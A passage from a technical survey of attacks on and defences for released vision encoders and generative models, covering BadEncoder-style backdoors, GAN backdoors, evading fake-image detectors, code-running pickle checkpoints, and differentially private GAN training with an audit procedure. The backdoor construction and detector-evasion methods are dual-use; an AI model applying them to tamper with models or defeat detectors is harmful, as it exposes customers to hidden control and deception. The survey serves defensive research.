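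An upstream developer can adversarially train an encoder before releasing it. Against one such encoder, Zheng and colleagues' attack caused errors on fewer than 30% of images after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45% with LoRA. But in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), adversarial training only slightly weakened the universal perturbation, which worked again when the researchers made it stronger.

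Most customers can't ask for a differently trained encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) therefore assumes that defenders control only the fine-tuning and don't know how the supplier trained the encoder. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) argues that existing defences fail under these conditions, partly because the downstream images differ from the pre-training images and partly because small changes to an encoder's weights can damage its features.

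### Backdoored encoders

A supplier can tamper with an encoder so that it leaks customers' data, as privacy backdoors do, or lets the supplier control the predictions of customers' classifiers. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) showed that backdoors planted in an upstream classifier could survive transfer to downstream systems for recognising traffic signs, irises and faces. Only one of the four defences tested stopped them, and it may have reduced accuracy.

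In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted a backdoor directly in an encoder trained without labels. The altered encoder gives any image containing a trigger, such as a small white square, nearly the same features as a reference image chosen by the attacker. For ordinary images, its features stay close to those of the original encoder. If the reference image shows a stop sign, a classifier that a customer trains on the altered encoder's features will probably label any image with the trigger as a stop sign, even if the customer's training data is clean.

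The backdoor is a feature collision that the attacker has built into the weights. The same visible mark works on almost any image, whereas in the earlier attack the attacker had to calculate a change for each photograph. Someone could also put the mark on a physical object.

| Encoder | Downstream task | Triggered images given the chosen label | Accuracy with clean encoder | Accuracy with backdoored encoder |
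|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, trained on CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | 99.7% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| Same | Traffic signs | 98.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Google's SimCLR, trained on ImageNet | Traffic signs | 98.9% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| CLIP | Traffic signs | 99.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| CLIP, classes described in words | STL-10 photographs | 99.96% | 94.6% | 92.8% |

Ordinary accuracy fell noticeably only in the last row, where the customer trains no classifier and instead compares each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a truck". The drop was 1.8 percentage points, but a customer would notice it only by testing a clean copy of the encoder.

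The attack works only if the customer's classifier gives the reference image the label that the attacker wants. With one picture of a truck as the reference, 99.7% of triggered images were classified as "truck", but with two other pictures, each used alone, the rates were 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three pictures together gave a rate of 99.2%. The experiments didn't test how well the backdoor would survive fine-tuning of the encoder, because the customers trained only new layers on frozen features.

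Jia and colleagues tried three existing defences:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that pushes a classifier toward one label, and reports a backdoor if its anomaly index exceeds 2. The backdoored classifiers scored 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25.
- MNTD trains a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. It was right 50% of the time on downstream classifiers and 52% on encoders, which is no better than guessing.
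- PatchGuard limits the influence of any small area of an image. It reduced the attack's success to between 46% and 60%, but could not guarantee a correct label for any test image.

The first result for traffic signs, 1.94, was barely below the threshold. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that MNTD, which they trained on 200 clean and 200 backdoored models, might do better with more training examples. They tested it on only six encoders.

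These defences were designed for classifiers. A check for encoders could search for a small pattern that gives many unrelated images nearly the same features, without needing labels or a downstream classifier. An attacker who expected this check could try to make the features of triggered images more varied while keeping them within the region that classifiers assign to the target label.

### Planted behaviour in generators

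*The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) examines backdoors in generative models, mainly GANs. A generator takes noise as input, so the trigger can be a particular noise vector. The model produces the attacker's chosen output for that vector, such as a shoe from a portrait generator, and normal images for other noise.

Looking at samples is a poor way to find such a backdoor. If one noise vector in ten million triggers it, a customer who generates 100,000 images has about a 1% chance of seeing the planted output. This rarity also limits the harm when customers draw their own noise at random. The risk is greater when a service accepts noise from its users, or when the supplier provides a list of recommended noise vectors.

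A developer who trains on images collected from the web, or runs a stranger's training code, could release a backdoored generator without knowing it. In their survey of attacks on GANs and VAEs, Sun and colleagues describe attackers who insert crafted records into the training set or alter the loss function.

### Discriminators used as detectors

A discriminator used to detect fakes has the usual weaknesses of a classifier, and Sun and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. It has also trained against only one generator. If an image has zero density under both the real data and that generator, the formula for the optimal discriminator becomes 0/0, so training sets no correct score for the image. A portrait from a newer diffusion model may be such an image. The discriminator will still return a score, which depends on how the network generalizes from its training images.

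A developer who wants to use a discriminator's score to detect fakes has to test it on images from generators that were not used in training, because a low error rate on images from the discriminator's own generator does not show that it can detect fakes from others.

Someone with the discriminator's weights can also evade it deliberately. GAN training uses the discriminator's gradient to make the generator's images more convincing, and an attacker can use the same gradient to alter a single image. Suppose a fake has 12,288 pixel values and a score of σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. If changing a pixel value by 0.01 in the right direction adds an average of 0.0005 to the number inside σ, changing all of them adds about 6.1. The score rises to σ(4.1) ≈ 0.98, although no pixel value has changed by more than 1% of its range.

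A Lipschitz constraint limits adversarial perturbations as well as membership leakage. Changing all 12,288 values in an image by 0.01 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.1. If the Lipschitz constant is 0.1, the score can rise by at most 0.11, from 0.12 to 0.23.

An attacker can evade a fake-image detector built on a public encoder such as DINOv2 without having the detector's own weights. The attacker alters a fake image until its features match those of a real photograph. A detector that uses only those features must then give both images the same score.

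Anomaly detectors like f-AnoGAN should be harder to fool in this way, because they also compare the scan with its reconstruction pixel by pixel. A small change could disguise a diseased scan's features, but most of the visible difference between the lesion and the healthy-looking reconstruction would remain. Causing false alarms may be easier, because the attacker only has to make the encoder produce a poor match for a healthy scan.

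### Checkpoint files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can also compromise the computer, even before the model processes any images. Developers often save weights with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include function calls. A malicious file can therefore run commands with the permissions of the person who opens it, for example to copy a hospital's patient records or install other software. The model may load and work normally afterwards.

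The safetensors format avoids this by storing only arrays of numbers and their names, types and shapes, so loading a file doesn't require running any of the publisher's code. PyTorch can also open pickle files in a restricted mode that accepts only weights and a few simple types of object, and recent versions do so by default. That protection depends on the restricted loader having no flaws, and users can switch it off when an older file won't open. Anyone who has to use such a file can convert it to safetensors on an isolated computer with no sensitive data.

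A safer file format such as safetensors protects only the loading step. The weights in the file can still contain a backdoor like BadEncoder's. Some publishers also supply their own Python code to define the network, and running that code is as risky as opening an untrusted pickle.

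## Which parts can be released safely

How much a release can leak about its training records depends on which files the developer publishes and how training used those records. Differential privacy is the only defence with a proven limit on this leakage. In a GAN, the parts covered by that limit depend on where the developer adds the noise that differential privacy requires.

### Private training of the discriminator

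The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD), which limits how far any one record can move a network's weights. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, apply it to a GAN's discriminator as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of about B real records, and have the generator produce B fake ones.
2. Calculate the discriminator's gradient for each record separately, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C. This is called clipping.
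3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the sum, and divide by 2B.
4. Update the discriminator with the result.
5. After every n_D discriminator updates, update the generator in the ordinary way, without noise.
6. After T discriminator updates, stop and calculate ε from T, the amount of noise, the share of records in each batch and the chosen δ.

In symbols, the gradient used in step 4 is

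(1/2B) × [Σ clip(g_i) + N(0, σ²C²I)], where clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Here g_i is the gradient for record i, and N(0, σ²C²I) is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC. If C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 12 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. No record can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise hides shifts of that size. Each update uses some of the privacy budget, so ε grows with T.

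The generator needs no separate privacy noise during training because it receives information about the real records only through the discriminator. The post-processing property of differential privacy extends the discriminator's guarantee to the generator, its samples and any detector built from them without using the records again. Publishing both networks therefore carries the same privacy guarantee as publishing only one.

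The guarantee applies to each record rather than each person. If a patient contributed four scans and ε is 1, the patient is protected only at ε = 4. Duplicate records weaken the guarantee in the same way.

### Choosing ε

Differential privacy with a negligible δ limits a membership attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this limit is 0.27% for ε = 1. At about ε = 6.9, it reaches 100% and so has no effect.

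A developer can use the same inequality to choose ε. When a tenth of the candidates are members, an attack meets Jebreel and colleagues' standard for reliability only if its true-positive rate is at least 171 times its false-positive rate. This is impossible if ε is below about 5.1 and δ is negligible. Many papers on private GANs use ε = 10, which is too high to rule out a reliable attack.

### Methods that protect only the generator

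Some methods save privacy budget by leaving the discriminator out of the guarantee. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, update the discriminator with its raw gradients, on the grounds that developers publish only the generator. The generator's gradient has two factors:

gradient for G's weights = (gradient for the generated image) × (effect of G's weights on that image)

The second factor doesn't depend on the real records once the generator's current weights are fixed, so GS-WGAN applies clipping and noise only to the first. Its training objective keeps the first factor's length near 1, so clipping at 1 removes little information. With a standard GAN objective, the measured lengths averaged about 12.

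*Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE* (Long, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes G-PATE, which trains many "teacher" discriminators on separate parts of the data. Each teacher calculates how a generated image should change. A random projection compresses these changes into fewer numbers, and the teachers vote on a range for each number. The generator receives only the noisy result of each vote. The teachers train without privacy protection because, in the paper's words, they "do not need to be published".

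*DataLens* (Wang, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar design. Each teacher votes "up" or "down" on only the pixels with the largest gradients. The system then adds noise to the vote totals and drops those without clear agreement. The proof covers this noisy vote, and therefore the generator and its samples, but not the teachers.

A developer who uses GS-WGAN, G-PATE or DataLens therefore can't safely reuse the discriminators, even if the model is described as differentially private. These discriminators could leak even more than an ordinary one, because each trains on a small share of the data, and small training sets are easy to memorise. With 1,000 discriminators, each would train on only 60 of MNIST's 60,000 images.

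PATE-GAN, an earlier method, adds a "student" discriminator that trains on generated records, which the teachers label through a noisy vote. Long and colleagues explain that the student never receives real data. A developer using PATE-GAN could publish the student and the generator, but not the teachers.

Adding noise inside a discriminator doesn't by itself guarantee privacy. In *Generating Artificial Data for Private Deep Learning*, Triastcyn and Faltings (2018) clipped the features in the second-to-last layer and added noise to them. They acknowledge that this gives the generator no formal privacy guarantee in nearly all existing GANs. Instead, they estimated the average privacy loss, a weaker measure than the worst-case loss. They also tested model inversion on face classifiers. A recognition system matched 11.0% of the reconstructions from an ordinary classifier to the right person,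 but only 0.3% of those from a classifier trained on their generated faces. They did not test membership inference.

### The cost in quality

DPSGD adds a lot of noise when a network has many weights. Bie and colleagues trained a discriminator with 1.72 million weights. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise vector has a typical length of √1,720,000 ≈ 1,311, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at each step and partly averages out.

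The noise weakens only the discriminator, which upsets the balance between the two networks. In ordinary training, the discriminator told real digits from generated ones about 60% of the time. With noise and one discriminator update per generator update, it did no better than guessing, so the generator had little to learn from. The researchers fixed this by making 50 discriminator updates for each generator update. They kept the total number of discriminator updates the same, so ε didn't change. A classifier trained on the generated digits then recognised 93% of real digits, up from 40%. Larger batches and a more flexible schedule raised this to 95.1%.

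The table compares the results of this improved version, labelled DPGAN, with results that Bie and colleagues collected from other papers. Each percentage shows how accurately a classifier trained only on generated images labels real ones. With an ordinary GAN, accuracy was 97.0% on MNIST and 79.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | MNIST, ε = 10 | MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 10 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 |
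|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN, improved | Discriminator and generator | 95.1% | 81.3% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| PATE-GAN | Student discriminator and generator | 66.7% | 41.7% | 62.2% | 42.2% |
| GS-WGAN | Generator | 80% | 14.3% | 65% | 16.6% |
| G-PATE | Generator | 80.9% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| DataLens | Generator | 80.7% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| DPDM, a diffusion model | Whole network | 97.3% | 95.3% | 84.9% | 79.4% |

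In these results, leaving the discriminator unprotected brought no benefit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other methods might also improve with more tuning. All the figures date from 2023 or earlier, and the images are small and simple. On colour photographs of faces, the improved DPGAN had an FID of 171 at ε = 10, compared with 30 for an ordinary GAN (lower is better).

Bie and colleagues evaluated only the generated images, not the discriminator's features. The noise added for privacy may have damaged those features, so a private discriminator may be safe to publish but not worth reusing. A linear probe on the features would show whether they were damaged.

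### Private encoders and diffusion models

DPSGD applies directly to masked autoencoders and diffusion models, because each record has its own training loss and therefore its own gradient to clip. For a diffusion model, the developer can also average a record's gradient over several noise levels before clipping. This makes the gradient more accurate without weakening the privacy guarantee. In Do and Alabi's 2026 tests, privately trained diffusion models resisted every attack, even at ε = 10.

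Contrastive encoders are harder to train privately. Their loss compares each image with the others in the batch, so replacing one image can change every gradient in that batch. Clipping each gradient therefore no longer limits one image's influence to the clipping threshold C, so the developer has to add more noise or change the loss.

Private training is much easier when only a small part of the network trains on sensitive records. If a discriminator combines a frozen public encoder with a linear head of 769 weights, only those weights need noise. With the same settings as above, the noise vector typically has length 28 instead of 1,311. As with private fine-tuning, the guarantee would cover the new records but not the encoder's pretraining data.

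### PrivGAN

Mukherjee and colleagues designed PrivGAN to reduce memorisation without adding noise to the gradients. It splits the training set into N parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. A further network, D_p, tries to identify which generator made an image, and the generators train to fool it as well as their own discriminators:

total = Σ_i [V(D_i, G_i) + λ × E_noise log D_p^i(G_i(z))]

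V is the ordinary GAN formula, D_p^i is the probability that D_p assigns to generator i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If a generator copied records from its own part of the data, D_p could easily recognise its images, so the extra term discourages copying.

The next table gives Mukherjee and colleagues' results for ordinary GANs and for PrivGAN with two pairs and λ = 10. The score gap is the total variation distance between the discriminator's score distributions for training and held-out records.

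| Dataset | LOGAN's attack on the discriminator (guessing: 10%) | Score gap | Attack on sets of records using samples (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% → 10% | 0.44 → 0.05 | 79% → 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% → 10% | 0.67 → 0.16 | 75% → 64% |
| LFW | 72% → 9% | 0.76 → 0.26 | 77% → 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% → 15% | 0.91 → 0.24 | 62% → 52% |

The LFW row shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a single attack. LOGAN's rule did slightly worse than guessing, but with a score gap of 0.26, another attack could reach a balanced accuracy of up to 63%. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, since the training set had only about 1,300 photographs.

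It is also unclear why PrivGAN protects its discriminators. They train directly on the records, and the extra loss term affects only the generators. The formula for the optimal discriminator implies that a generator that copies less should leave a wider gap between the scores of members and non-members. The measured improvement probably depends on the discriminators staying far from that optimum, and a longer training run or a larger network could bring them closer to it.

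Higher values of λ also made the images worse and less varied. Mukherjee and colleagues advise developers who share a PrivGAN model to withhold D_p, because an attacker could use it to infer membership. They also suggest publishing only some of the generator–discriminator pairs.

### MEGAN and MIMGAN

*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* proposes two other designs. An ordinary generator tries to push the discriminator's score for its images toward 1. In MEGAN, the generator instead maximises the discriminator's uncertainty,

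H(D) = −D log D − (1 − D) log(1 − D)

which is highest when D = 0.5. Only the generator's objective changes, so MEGAN needs no additional network.

MIMGAN trains an added network to predict a training record from a generated image, and trains the generator to make this prediction difficult. But the method pairs each generated image with a randomly chosen record, so the added network can learn little beyond what a typical record looks like. The MIMGAN paper describes the method as heuristic.

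The next table gives the accuracy of LOGAN's attack (guessing would be right 10% of the time) and a classifier-based quality score. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* describes this score inconsistently, in one place as a test on generated images and in another as a test on real ones.

| Model | MNIST, attack | MNIST, quality | Fashion-MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, quality |
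|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 59% | 97% | 45% | 81% |
| MEGAN | 12% | 94% | 12% | 77% |
| MIMGAN | 13% | 93% | 11% | 78% |
| PrivGAN | 12% | 78% | 13% | 67% |
| DP-GAN | 10% | 60% | 10% | 56% |

In these results, differential privacy appears to greatly reduce quality, but the comparison gives only δ for DP-GAN, not ε. Poor tuning could also explain much of DP-GAN's low quality, given how much Bie and colleagues improved the same basic method.

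MEGAN also reduced the score gap on MNIST from 0.35 to 0.06. But the paper tested both designs only with attacks that use the discriminator's score. Someone with the weights could also examine the features, which can differ even when the scores are alike.

### Simpler precautions

Stopping training early reduces leakage, and held-out records can help a developer decide when to stop. In one MNIST example from *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, the discriminator gave training, held-out and generated images similar scores after 100 epochs. Several hundred epochs later, it scored the training images high and the other two groups low. A developer who monitored these scores could stop before they separated. A widening gap is a useful warning, but a small average gap doesn't prove the discriminator is safe to release, because it can hide a few badly exposed records.

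Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can also reduce overfitting. According to the same paper, choosing the dropout rate and which layers to apply it to takes trial and error, and dropout considerably slows GAN training, which is already unstable.

More training data protects the generator much sooner than the discriminator, as the *GAN-Leaks* tests on medical records showed. Removing duplicates also helps, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, it reduced the number of copied images by only about a quarter.

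### Training without sharing the discriminator

Several hospitals can train a GAN together without any of them holding the discriminator. Multiparty computation does this by splitting every number into random-looking shares. In a simplified example, one server holds 5.1 and another holds −4.4, which add up to a weight of 0.7. Neither server can work out the weight alone, but together they can calculate with it by exchanging messages. The method makes training much slower, and the protection fails if enough of the servers combine their shares.

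Multiparty computation hides the discriminator, but the finished generator leaks as much as one trained normally on the same records. Hospitals that want to publish the generator still need differential privacy, and they can add the noise inside the joint computation.

GS-WGAN has a simpler version for data held by separate owners. Each owner keeps its own discriminator and shares only clipped, noisy gradients for the generated images. Chen and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee holds even if the central server isn't trustworthy.

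### Matching the defence to the release

| Released part | Sensitive data that shaped it | Main attacks | Applicable defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic samples | Training records, through the discriminator in a GAN or directly in a diffusion model | Rebuilt discriminator, comparison with reference data, extraction | Any private training that covers the generator; fewer samples |
| GAN generator weights | Training records, through the discriminator | The same, plus a search for the closest reconstruction | Any private training that covers the generator |
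| Discriminator with its score | Training records, directly | A threshold on the score | DPSGD on the discriminator; otherwise withhold it |
| Discriminator without its last layer | Training records, directly | Attacks on features, with unknown success | The same |
| Encoder or diffusion model weights | Pretraining records, directly | Reconstruction or denoising error; extraction from diffusion models | Private pretraining |
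| Feature service | Pretraining records; stored vectors also describe customers' inputs | Similarity between altered copies, feature inversion | Private pretraining; access controls and deletion for stored vectors |
| Downstream model | Pretraining and fine-tuning records | TMI for pretraining records, LiRA for fine-tuning records | Private training at both stages |

Differential privacy in the last column protects only training records. It doesn't prevent copying, adversarial inputs or backdoors.

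Before publishing any of these parts, a developer can run an audit:

1. Remove near-duplicates, then set aside a random share of the records before training. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this share should contain at least 10,000 records, which would give about ten false positives.
2. List every file in the release. Training checkpoints often include the discriminator and running averages of recent gradients, which may also carry information about the records.
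3. Run the strongest known attacks on each part, using both training records and the records set aside. Keep the records for setting thresholds separate from those for measuring results.
4. Report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and look individually at the most exposed records.
5. Test the exact model that will be published, because leakage can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed.
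6. If the model is supposed to be differentially private, compare the results with the claimed ε.

The last step can expose a mistake in the private training. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ, and an attack correctly identifies 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Allowing for sampling error, the true ε is then at least ln(0.02 / 0.001) ≈ 3.0, so either the code or the calculation of ε is wrong. A weak attack result doesn't confirm the claim, because a better attack might succeed.
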